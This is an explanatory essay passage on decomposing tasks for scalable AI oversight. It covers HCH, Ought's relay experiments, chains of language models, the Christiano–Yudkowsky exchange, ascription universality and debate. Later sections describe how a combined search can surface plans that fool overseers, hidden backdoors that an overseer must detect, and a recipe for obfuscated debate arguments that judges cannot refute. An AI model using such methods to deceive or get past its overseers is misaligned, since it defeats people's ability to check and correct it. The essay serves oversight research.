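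The writer offers a rough formula for this. If each answer adds a fixed fraction *c* to what a person understands about a problem, after *t* questions their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)ᵗ. Suppose, for illustration, that a member of HCH has an hour, asks 60 questions and gains 50% from each answer. The total factor is 1.5⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰. Someone thinking alone, with no copies to supply finished answers, might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, but would still catch up after about 49,000 questions. At ten seconds per question, that takes less than a week of continuous thought, and the lone thinker can continue for years.

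On this model, a member given a hard enough task runs out of time even if every copy answers perfectly. Adding more levels to the tree doesn't help, because the limit is on how many times one person can alternate between asking and learning. The formula is a guess about how thinking works, and no measurements support it. A member who could pass everything they had understood to a fresh copy would also escape the limit. But the model identifies a specific way in which the work of finding a decomposition could itself be hard to decompose.

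The writer was 85% confident that Ought would not get a team of newcomers, with at most 30 minutes each, to solve a textbook's hardest exercise, but thought it about 80% likely that debate would not fail for any fundamental reason.

### People who can do every part

Psychologists have tested whether people who fail at a task can still do all its parts. They were studying *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve complex problems too unfamiliar for learned skills to help much. In a common test, a 2 × 2 grid contains three figures and an empty cell. The person has to work out what changes from the first figure in the top row to the second, then apply the same change to the figure in the bottom row.

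Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, made versions of these puzzles in which each figure had three features. People drew the missing figure instead of choosing it from a list, so they could work out one feature, draw it and move on to the next without remembering anything. In one experiment they also had unlimited time. Almost the only remaining difficulty was seeing that the figure had three parts and dealing with them one by one. The *combined* layout showed all three features in a single grid, while the *separated* layout gave each feature its own grid.

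Adults with low fluid intelligence did poorly on the combined layout, but their errors largely disappeared on the separated one. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Duncan works, reports that scores on the modified test correlated strongly with scores on a traditional intelligence test. Duncan and colleagues concluded that the critical function in fluid intelligence is splitting a complex whole into simple parts and attending to each part separately.

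*Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 115 children aged six to ten. Each child attempted ten puzzles in each layout, again without a time limit. On average, the children drew 56% of the features correctly in the combined layout and 89% in the separated one. They also started drawing sooner in the separated layout, after about 7 seconds instead of 11. Unlike adults with lower fluid intelligence, children with lower fluid intelligence didn't benefit more than their peers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that children of this age may all, like the low-scoring adults, rarely split a figure without help.

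Before the test, the experimenter had taken the children through simpler examples one feature at a time, so they had seen the general method, but they still had to find the parts of each new figure. Doing the separated puzzles first didn't improve their scores on the combined ones, so the children didn't learn to split puzzles themselves by working on ones that were already split. O'Brien and colleagues can't rule out that the combined layout also put more strain on memory, which would account for some of the difference.

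In both experiments, the researchers split the puzzles themselves, knowing how they had built them. Once they had separated the features, people with little of the ability the test measures could do nearly everything that remained. This is good evidence that choosing a split can be the hard part, even when there are only three pieces. If Duncan and colleagues are right about fluid intelligence, the ability to choose a split may be most of what makes a system capable, so a plan to replace one capable system with many weak ones can't treat that choice as a minor detail.

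### How people choose a split

People find ways to split everyday tasks, but they can't be comparing every possible split. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, point out that a brute-force search for the best decomposition takes more computation than solving the task itself. They propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse. For example, someone going from work to a post office might head first for a familiar café roughly on the way, because planning two short trips is easier than planning the whole route.

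To test this, Correa and colleagues had 806 people navigate maps. The researchers first compared several theories on all 11,117 possible connected maps with eight locations, then randomly chose 30 from those that suited the experiment. Each participant made 30 trips between locations with no direct connection. During a trip, the screen showed only the connections from the current location. Afterwards, participants said which location they would go through or set as a subgoal on a given trip.

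Their answers fitted the proposal better than two rival theories of how people ought to decompose tasks, but they fitted a simple rule of thumb best, which is to choose locations that lie on many of the shortest routes. People could roughly estimate which locations these are by remembering the places they often pass through, without having to search for the best split. The researchers added short trips to other locations to make sure participants weren't just naming the place they had visited most.

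Rules of thumb like this work when many trips share the same map, because a useful crossroads remains useful on later trips. They help less with a problem unlike any the solver has met. For example, experience walking around a town would not suggest multiplying all the primes and adding 1.

Correa and colleagues also found that whether a split is good depends on how the worker searches. On a simple grid, setting the midpoint of the route as a subgoal reduced the amount of search for two systematic methods but increased it for a method that wanders at random, because a random walker can easily reach the goal without passing through the midpoint.

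### Splits that suit the worker

The same dependence appears in AI systems that write programs. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that have to find a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. In one example, the input is the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 and the output is 14, 4. The intended program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. One network, the decomposer, predicts what the list should be after the next step, here 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. A second network, the solver, then looks for an operation that produces that list.

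Researchers usually train a decomposer to imitate reference splits taken from the program that generated the task. In this example, a decomposer trained that way predicted 7, 0, 2, 3, −1. Three of the five numbers are right, so the prediction is close by the training measure, but it is useless because none of the available operations can produce it. Subtracting 2 can't, since it would have to turn one of the 1s in the original list into 0 and the other into −1.

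Zenkner and colleagues kept the same solver but trained another decomposer on the reference splits, also rewarding it for proposing splits from which the solver could recover the right operation. On two sets of list-processing tasks, the new decomposer matched the reference splits less often but solved more tasks. On string-processing tasks, whose steps must come in a fixed order, it did no better than the old one.

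The researchers then gave the solver the reference splits, which divide each task into single operations and are correct by construction. The solver still failed on some tasks that it could solve with the new decomposer's help. Fewer than 2% of the solutions to those tasks matched the reference program. On these tasks, the solver needed a different split from the valid one it was given.

An argument that a task decomposes for one group of workers therefore may not apply to another group, even if both can do pieces of the same size. The better decomposer learned from tasks whose complete solutions the researchers already had, and when they removed the reference splits from its training, the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. The experiment shows that a trained network can choose splits well in a small programming language, but not how to train one for problems that nobody has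 solved.

### When existence is enough

Sometimes it doesn't matter who found a decomposition. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that 83 divides 8,051, whether the person who suggested 83 was a mathematician, a liar or someone guessing at random.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to hard mathematics. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does the clerks' job, checking by rote that each tiny step follows from earlier ones. It checks every proof the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. A theorem is true if a valid proof of it exists, so once the kernel has accepted one, the existence of the decomposition is enough to establish the theorem.

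For example, OpenAI's AI found the algorithm behind the company's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean. A reader can accept the result without trusting OpenAI or its model, or knowing how the model arrived at the idea.

The same case shows how little we can infer from a checkable proof about the ability needed to find it. Researchers who had missed the algorithm for more than 25 years posted simpler proofs within days of seeing it. They could have followed and improved such an argument long before they could have found it. Although the Lean proof is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, it is no evidence that a crowd of kernels, or of weaker models, would have discovered it.

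### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but it can't check that this is the statement people had in mind. To refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in Lean, somebody has to define 3-SAT, say what counts as an algorithm and how to count its steps, and combine these definitions in the right order.

Putting "for each *n*" before "there is a program" can make the formal statement worthless. The intended claim is that one program solves 3-SAT problems with any number of statements *n*, and that for every constant *c* above 0 it takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. With the order swapped, the claim becomes that for each large *n* some program solves all the problems with *n* statements that quickly. This is trivially true, because for any particular *n* there are only finitely many different problems, leaving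 out repeated conditions, and a Turing machine with a gigantic table of rules could have all the answers built in. It would read the problem from left to right, use its state to record everything read so far, and answer at the end, after about as many steps as the problem has symbols.

Lean would accept a proof of either statement. The second allows a different program for each problem size and doesn't restrict who has to find those programs. This is how one-piece circuits could "solve" the halting problem.

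People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Mazor and Pass's proof also provides independent support, because it reaches the same conclusion in a form that specialists can read.

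## How weak must the pieces be, and how much may pass between them?

The easiest decomposition to find gives the whole task to one very able worker. Its size and depth are both 1, so limits on size, depth and the decomposer can't exclude it. A limit on how capable each piece may be can exclude it, if we can measure how able the workers have to be.

### Minutes, model size and success rates

In Ought's thought experiment, each worker had 15 minutes. Time is easy to measure, but a short task can require long training. A radiologist may recognise a tumour within seconds, after ten years of study and practice.

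The same problem affects a common measure of AI ability. METR, a research organisation, rates AI systems in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by how long their tasks take skilled people. The professionals it times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, so a professional doing a two-hour task has already practised for about 5,000 times as long. The tasks are self-contained, so two hours is how long a trained engineer new to the project would need.

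The figures are also less exact than they look. In January 2026, one of the measure's main developers at METR (2026) warned that many people overstate its precision and that the measure doesn't describe how long an AI can work independently. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%.

Measuring work in minutes can also overstate the ability it requires. The clerks who work through a language model's computation by hand need no ability beyond arithmetic, even though a single token takes them 63,000 years.

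Another option is to limit the size or price of the model that does each piece. Meyerson and colleagues use price per token as a stand-in for intelligence when they compare the small model in their million-move experiment with more expensive ones. But a small model can be extremely good at one task. Wei's network for multiplying 4,096-digit binary numbers has only 321 parameters. Size doesn't reliably rank even general-purpose models. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) reports a test in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 42% of the items right, while three of Anthropic's commercial models got between 9% and 18%. The test had only 22 items, and Gowda doesn't explain the result.

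A more precise standard is to require a particular weak model to succeed at every piece. The model's success rate depends on what the prompt contains. In Gowda's tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57% when it received only a request and the scene to edit, and 89% when the prompt also listed the available operations and the names of the scene's parts.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports a much larger jump on 56 small text games with hidden rules. A weak model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts when it had to work out the rules, and in 95.8% when it received a note of at most 300 characters explaining them. Playing with the note is an easy piece only because someone who knew the rules had written the note.

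The requirement therefore has to cover everyone who contributes, including whoever writes the prompts. If a particular model fails at the whole task but succeeds at every piece, and no one more capable wrote any of the messages, the split has made the task easier for that model. Measuring minutes or model size can't establish this, because neither measure compares how the same worker does on the pieces and on the whole.

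### Moving work out of the model

Gowda proposes dividing a task between an ordinary program, the *host*, and a language model, then running the system with models of many sizes. This test doesn't need a scale of ability. As the models grow, accuracy should stay the same on work that has really moved to the host and still rise on the rest.

If *x* is the request and *H* is the host, the host's answer is

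*y* = *H*(*x*),

which doesn't involve a model at all. The output of the whole system is

*z* = *E*(*H*(*x*), *M*(*R*(*x*, *H*(*x*)))),

where *R* turns whatever is left into a question for the model *M*, and *E* checks and carries out the result. The output *z* can therefore still depend on the model.

Gowda tried this on a program for editing three-dimensional scenes. For a request such as "make Maya's hat red", the system must find the right part of the scene, choose an operation and extract a value, here "red". Some requests combine several operations. A separate task is to name a part that has no label yet. Nine models, from one with 494 million weights up to Fable 5.1, attempted 88 items. At first they did everything themselves. Then a host found the parts, chose the operations and separated combined requests wherever the wording was unambiguous. The table gives four of the models'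 accuracy before and after this change.

| Task | 0.5 billion weights | 14 billion weights | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the part | 5% → 91% | 45% → 91% | 59% → 91% | 68% → 91% |
| Choose the operation | 9% → 86% | 95% → 86% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 86% |
| Several operations | 0% → 85% | 62% → 85% | 77% → 85% | 85% → 85% |
| Extract the value | 68% → 86% | 95% → 91% | 95% → 91% | 95% → 91% |
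| Name a part | 67% → 67% | 89% → 89% | 89% → 89% | 100% → 100% |
| Overall | 27% → 85% | 77% → 89% | 84% → 89% | 89% → 90% |

The smallest model gained the most. Working alone, it produced no readable operation on 51 of the 88 items. With the host, this never happened, and its average answer shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26.

The level scores in the first two rows follow from the equation, as Gowda acknowledges. The experiment measured how much of the task a host could take over and how well it did the work. The host made mistakes, and eight of the nine models ended up with the wrong operation on the same three requests out of 22. Sonnet and Fable had chosen correctly on all 22 without the host, so the split worsened their results on this part of the task.

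The evidence that accuracy still rises on the remainder is weak. Only nine items asked for a name, and the models got between six and nine of them right. If two equally good models made three mistakes between them on nine items each, one particular model would make all three about one time in ten. The rise isn't steady either, since the model with 1.5 billion weights did better than the one with 3 billion.

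The model still had to extract the value after the change, yet seven of the nine models scored the same 91% on it. Equal scores can therefore also mean that a piece is easy enough for nearly every model tested. Claude Haiku 5.5 disagreed with the smallest model on two choices of operation and one choice of part, although the host should have settled most of these. Gowda has no explanation for this. Most of the commercial models' results come from single runs, and Gowda measured only scene editing.

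The test also puts no limit on *H*. If the host were a copy of the strongest model available, with its random choices fixed, accuracy would stay level as the other model grew, because the capable model would now be the host. Gowda's host is an ordinary program, but people had to write it and label the parts of each scene in advance so that it could work. Naming parts is also the one task that Gowda couldn't move out of the model.

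### Results short enough to pass on

Even when each weak worker can do its piece, the group can fail because the workers have too much to tell one another. The essays that formalise factored cognition start from a related puzzle. Most people feel that thinking about a problem for an hour differs from solving a subproblem of it, but whatever someone learns in that hour also answers some question. The essays propose defining a subproblem as work whose useful result is short.

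The example is a search for the best move in a chess game. After studying the position for an hour, a player has many ideas about many moves and probably can't summarise them briefly. But a player who studies only whether to move the bishop to e5 may find that it lets the opponent give check four turns later, and the rest of the search needs only the conclusion "Be5 is terrible".

Keeping the results that pass between pieces short matters more as a project grows. Suppose a program needs 900,000 lines, and an amateur can write 50 correct lines of a small program in an hour. At that rate the program would take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for a hundred amateurs who each work 30 hours a week. The writer guesses that the real figure is at least 20 times higher, because each line becomes harder to write when it has to fit with more of the others. If the program splits into three parts of 300,000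 lines, and a brief specification describes how each pair of parts connects, each part is only slightly harder to write than a separate program of that length. If the difficulty of a line grew in proportion to the number of lines it might affect, the split would reduce the total work to about a third.

The writer calls this *hiding complexity* and suggests judging a decomposition by how much it hides. Real splits are rarely this clean, and finding a clean one is part of the work. Each team also still has to split its own 300,000 lines further.

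A limit on results alone would be easy to get around. The question "Is this plan safe?" has a one-word answer, but a worker may have to read a thousand pages to give it. The interface therefore has to include what a worker receives as well as what the worker returns.

The clerks who simulate a neural network by hand fail this test even though all their pieces are trivial. Each clerk hides only one multiplication or addition, so together they must pass on some 200 billion results per token. Grouping the clerks into departments doesn't help much. In a layer where every unit takes input from every unit below, half of all connections would run between two equal departments, and 90% would run between ten. A department that covered a whole layer would pass on perhaps 4,096 numbers per token and hide hundreds of millions of steps, but it would no longer be a trivial piece, and nobody outside it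 could say what the numbers mean.

### Rooms and cubicles

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described the same property in physical and social systems. His *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and depends on them only in aggregate over a long time.

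Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions between cubicles within a room insulate badly. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are nearly equal, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the later changes, so a single number, a short result in the essay writer's sense, replaces the readings from all the room's cubicles. This depends on drawing the boundaries in the right places, because a "room" made up of one cubicle from each real room would have no useful average.

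Near-decomposability is informative because a system could easily lack it. Simon notes that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems have it, and fewer still if the interactions between parts must be very weak. He also thinks that in nature such systems are common, more so than systems in which everything affects everything else about equally. An economy is mostly nearly decomposable, since the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few others, but household consumption has strong links to most industries and needs separate treatment.

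Solvers can need far fewer attempts when they can tell after each choice whether it was right. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If every dial clicks at its correct setting, the click is a one-bit message that lets a burglar set the dials one at a time, and the expected number of attempts falls from 50 billion billion to 500.

### Ten minutes each

Ought tested whether people could pass unfinished work along a chain. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Every ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over the shared notes and code, until somebody found the right answer, which the website can check automatically. One player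 working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

The volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. After 13 attempts at one of the unsolved problems, the answer was off by only a hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one line of code. The program had to record which digits a number contained, and that line marked the first digit as absent. The bug remained when the last player finished, because ten minutes was too short to find it in a program of that size.

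One player recalled making the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step. Writing a fast test for prime numbers, for example, took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the full problem. At other times the player opened a ten-page document with no obvious next step, and reading it used up the whole turn. The ten-minute limit divided the work by time, so players had to find subproblems with short results themselves, and the notes often contained none.

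Ought concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient for such problems than working alone. The organisers hadn't compared the two rigorously, and they thought players might improve with practice. The project's leader later said that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could also explain the poor results.

The small amount of work per problem is another reason for caution. The 40 problems took 48 hours in total, which averages 72 minutes each, or about an hour without the 41-player chain. Some programmers working alone would also have failed in an hour. The successes are ambiguous too, because one person may have done all the work. According to one participant's account, retold by a critic of factored cognition, progress mostly came when one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

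### Chains of language models

Liu repeated the relay idea with language models in November 2026, using the games with hidden rules. One agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. For comparison, eight agents played once each, and each received only a 300-character note from the one before. The starting position changed every time, so a note was useful only if it contained something true of the game in general. Players scored from 0 to 5.

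All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent after four games. For the other two, it did as well as a single agent after two and a half or three.

Liu then changed one condition at a time. The table gives average scores over the last four games for gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, on the ten games where its chain lost the most.

| What each player receives | What the note's writer has read | Score |
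|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | the record of every earlier game | 3.47 |
| Complete record of earlier games | no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of earlier games | no note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the complete record did as well as one that had played every game itself, so replacing the agent did not hurt performance. The length of the notes explains only part of the loss, since the designers had fitted all the rules into 300 characters. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. If a rule becomes visible only after several games, no single agent in the chain has seen enough to write it down, and the observations that would have revealed it are lost.

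This makes the essay writer's proposal more precise. The rules of a game are a short result, but one attempt at the game often can't be reduced to a short result, because nobody knows yet which details will matter.

The notes preserved mistakes as well as knowledge, much like the 41-player chain. If a rule was correct in one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes, it was also correct in the next 89% of the time. If it was wrong, the error was repeated 60% of the time and corrected 16% of the time. Someone discussing Ought's experiment had suggested that one player in every few should only organise the notes. Liu tried something similar by asking each agent to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, but the score on the ten hardest-hit games barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.57. Allowing 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83, because longer notes had room for observations as well as conclusions.

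The loss in those ten games was larger than usual. Over all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol scored 3.77 in the chain and 4.41 with its own memory. In an earlier experiment, chains of people learned new video games about as fast as individuals did, though the people in the chains could pass on a route as well as the rules. Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in software engineering or other real work.

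The million-move experiment by Meyerson and colleagues had far more handovers and lost nothing, because little information had to pass between calls. Twenty disks on three pegs can be in 3²⁰ arrangements, so recording one takes only 32 bits. Even after half a million moves, a call needed only the current position and the previous move. A half-finished solution to a mathematical puzzle can't be described as compactly, at least until somebody understands the puzzle.

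### One part that won't split

The critic who retold the participant's account had expected the relay to fail. He accepts that many problems split well, including most manufacturing, and is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But he objects to relying on decomposition for everything. Making advanced AI safe by splitting up the work would require splitting a great many subproblems, and a single one that people can't split without missing something crucial could ruin the result. If a project had 500 subproblems and people had a 99% chance of splitting each one, independently of the rest, they would have about a 0.7% chance of splitting them all.

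The same applies to the capability the pieces require. If a project has 499 easy pieces and one that needs a genius, weak workers can't complete it alone. Splitting it may still be worthwhile, since the genius then has less to do.

The critic's evidence comes mostly from working life. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one, but the critic expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract. An engineer in the same debate described teams of ten whose members constantly had to explain things to each other. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes disappeared when someone realised the customer needed something else. The engineer thought such a project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of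 the time. These are experiences and expectations rather than measurements, but they describe work whose parts interact too strongly to be nearly decomposable.

One participant replied that HCH, unlike a company, is made up of copies of one person, who share the same goals and cost almost nothing, so the tree can include any number of coordinators. Economists' models of why firms are inefficient generally assume that people have different interests, and most of the inefficiency disappears without that assumption. The critic answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks people mainly lack information about what other people's work requires.

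A shared house in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic supports both sides. Its members trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. The negotiations largely stopped after they agreed that each person would estimate the risk of infection from an activity and pay the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. Shared goals hadn't been enough, but the price was a short message, and the people who stayed at home didn't need any other details of an outing.

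Another participant argued that small human trials are weak evidence about very large trees. Before the relay began, this person had predicted that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long as working alone, or over 1,500 players, so its failure wasn't a surprise. The participant argued that a company must teach a new way of working to each employee, but a tree of identical models can develop an elaborate one once and use it everywhere. A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers could also use strategies too large for any human organisation. The critic accepted the point about teaching and wanted someone to test it on people. He rejected the argument from size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and because one could defend almost any failed method by saying it might work at an enormous scale.

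Liu's chains bear on this dispute, although they have only eight links and no branches. They consist of cheap copies of one model with the same goal, and they still lose much of what they learn, so shared goals and cheap labour don't solve the problem by themselves. Neither did the new ways of writing notes that Liu tried. Letting each writer consult the full record recovered most of the loss for the two strongest models on their worst games, so a better way of working may help. But that method lets more pass between workers. A model can read the record of eight short games, but no worker could read more than a tiny fraction of the records of a billion others. Christiano also assumed that people could pass along references to one another's work when he guessed that a tree of them could get from no calculus to general relativity. A claim that such a tree can do a task therefore has to limit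 how much each worker may look up, as well as how much the workers send one another.

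## If every piece can be trusted, can the whole?

Suppose a split meets every limit discussed so far. It has few pieces and a short chain, weak workers can find it and carry it out, and little has to pass between them. Suppose also that every worker is honest and means well. Supervising AI this way still requires the combined result to be safe, and trustworthy workers don't guarantee that.

### The Chinese Room, reversed

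Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it pursues the goals that people intended. In 2018 the AI safety research institute MIRI published co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of Christiano's amplification scheme, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky began by saying that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned, a point on which he expected them to agree.

Yudkowsky argued for it by drawing the opposite conclusion from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and his replies convince people outside that someone inside knows Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer would do and still understands no Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though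 the man doesn't. If so, the man's other qualities don't carry over to the room either. If the room orders dinner, the man can't make it order what he likes, because he doesn't know it's ordering dinner.

The same goes for kindness. Yudkowsky imagines good people who have learned to operate the parts of a Turing machine. Their goodness has no effect on what the machine computes. Letting them break the rules when they think it's right wouldn't help, because someone who has to write a 0 or a 1 can't tell which would prevent harm.

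The trivial decomposition of any harmful program refutes the general rule that a whole can be trusted if every piece can. A narrower rule might still hold, with some extra condition under which the result does reflect the workers' good intentions. Yudkowsky wanted to know what condition Christiano had in mind.

### Agents who live for a day

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described the unsimplified version of the scheme as people who each live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of others, and none of whom is aware of the whole. Yudkowsky named it the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The limit was a day because a model has to learn from many examples of what a person does, and these would cost too much if each took a month.

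Yudkowsky then asked how a system of agents could invent *Hessian-free optimisation* if each agent is clever but starts its day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. Hessian-free optimisation is a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope is changing. A network with a million weights has a trillion of them, and the method uses them without writing them all out. Yudkowsky chose it because, although second derivatives can be compared to acceleration, he knew of no everyday picture of the method that would let someone without calculus use it in a design.

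He thought the agents could succeed only by running the code of a general AI that none of them understood, like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". In that case, no agent could tell whether the method served a good purpose or a bad one.

The argument is strongest if understanding has to be held entirely by one worker. It might instead be spread over many workers, as in a well-divided software project where each team knows its own part and a short specification of the others. A manager who can't do calculus may still know that the network being built is for sorting mail. But the manager has to rely on other workers' reports, and Ought's relay and Liu's chains of models both lost a lot of information in such reports.

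Christiano proposed to settle the matter by experiment, but using a different task, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He expected to manage tasks that looked harder to him, but wasn't sure which ones Yudkowsky would consider hard. Models have since invented important algorithms, including the one that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Those models were very capable and worked on whole problems, so their success isn't evidence about agents who know only arithmetic.

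### Capability without harmful optimisation

Christiano also denied ever having argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned", the premise Yudkowsky had attributed to him. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat.

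This reply avoids the Chinese Room objection. If clerks copy out a program that plans cyberattacks, the way their work is combined adds harmful optimisation, so Christiano's scheme would exclude them however kind they were. But the condition is hard to check, because the optimisation may not be visible in any one worker's job.

Suppose each worker looks at one plan and gives it a mark. One plan in a billion really is excellent, while one in ten million is harmful but looks excellent to the worker. Someone who considers a thousand plans has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a harmful plan of this kind. A tree of a billion workers who pass the best marks upwards will find about 100 such harmful plans and one excellent plan, all with full marks. If the worker at the top picks one at random, it will be harmful about 99% of the time. No worker wanted this or was searching for plans that fool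 people, but the way they were combined amounted to such a search.

Yudkowsky described a more extreme form, in which the agents together run a clever search for whatever they would approve of most. He expected the search to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed entirely. He wrote that if aligned agents carry out unaligned optimisation, "we're back to square one", and that amplification works only if capability can grow without such optimisation. He described their remaining disagreement as one about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to find and test simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

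Both men therefore agreed that good workers aren't enough to make the whole trustworthy, but they disagreed about whether a task can be split in a way that raises capability without the harmful kind of search.

Yudkowsky also objected that it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out a phone signal. He admired the scheme because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have no hidden behavior that the person lacked. But an imitation that people merely can't tell from the original gives no protection against anything people can't detect. Christiano replied that he didn't expect perfect imitation either. He relied on a smarter overseer with access to the inner workings of the weaker system, and on techniques for finding the situations in which a system would behave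 badly. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

### Knowing everything the computation knows

Christiano later tried to define what such an overseer would need, which he called *ascription universality*. The overseer must be at least as well informed as any computation it oversees. For example, if a computation designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would work, the overseer must know about the backdoor.

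To make this exact, we have to say what a computation "knows". A chess program doesn't state any beliefs. We could treat it as trying to win and infer which moves it thinks are good, or treat it as imitating a human and infer which moves it expects people to play. Christiano asks the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that *any* reasonable procedure would ascribe to the computation, so he doesn't have to choose between these interpretations.

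A reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs must not do the hard work itself. If a procedure factored a huge number and then ascribed the answer to a stone as a belief, an overseer for stones would have to factor huge numbers, even though the stone had contributed nothing. Procedures that ascribe silly beliefs are harmless. If a procedure ascribes to an adding program opinions about which sums please God, an overseer can easily do as well, because those opinions have no basis.

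The overseer's own beliefs are easier to establish, because people can ask it questions in English. Christiano couldn't require it to be more accurate than the computation about everything, since even a bad guesser is sometimes lucky. He compares the two from the point of view of a third party, such as the engineers who build the system. Let E be the third party's expectation and E₁ the overseer's. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the computation's if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

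E(X | Φ) = E(E₁(X) | Φ).

Suppose the engineers learn that the overseer puts the chance of an accident at 10% and the computation puts it at 60%. If the overseer dominates the computation, the engineers should also estimate 10%, and they should trust the overseer whatever else they learn about the disagreement.

No fixed overseer could do this for every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano lets the overseer grow with the computation, but wants it to be only slightly more powerful, just as a general-purpose Turing machine can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. The size of the gap matters in practice. In their exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky both rejected a scheme that would run a million times slower than its competitors. Yudkowsky might have accepted one that was twenty times slower, but Christiano thought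 even a factor of ten was almost hopeless.

Clerks who copy a model's arithmetic don't meet the condition. When asked whether a plan is a trick, they can only work out the model's own answer, which may be a lie. A real overseer has to interpret the computation. In one of Christiano's examples, a computation simulates a room with Alice and Bob in it, atom by atom. The simulation may contain a great deal of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer has to find the link between the atoms and the people, and Christiano hopes that this takes little more work than finding the simulation did.

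Much of this is still informal. "Reasonable" has no definition, and whether an overseer qualifies depends on who is judging. A debate with Alice as judge might satisfy Alice, but not someone who knows a relevant fact that she doesn't. Christiano thought the safety of amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets the condition. He was tentatively optimistic, but had no proof, and he thought practical versions would need further ideas. Ascription universality makes the requirement more precise, but it doesn't provide evidence that HCH meets it.

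### An error that nobody can find

Debate seems to need less from the overseer, because an opponent points out the mistakes. A serious problem is that the opponent can't always pinpoint them. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

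The recipe is easiest to see in logic. A debater, Alice, has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that "if A, then F". Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, her first claim is false, and if A is true, her second one is. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of the claims is false, but he can't say which without finding out whether A is true.

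Let G be the claim "if A, then F". Alice can defend A and G in the same way, with new statements B and C. She now has four steps, exactly one of which is false.

| The facts | The false step |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | if B, then A |
| A is false and B is false | if "if B, then A", then A |
| A is true and C is true | if C, then G |
| A is true and C is false | if "if C, then G", then G |

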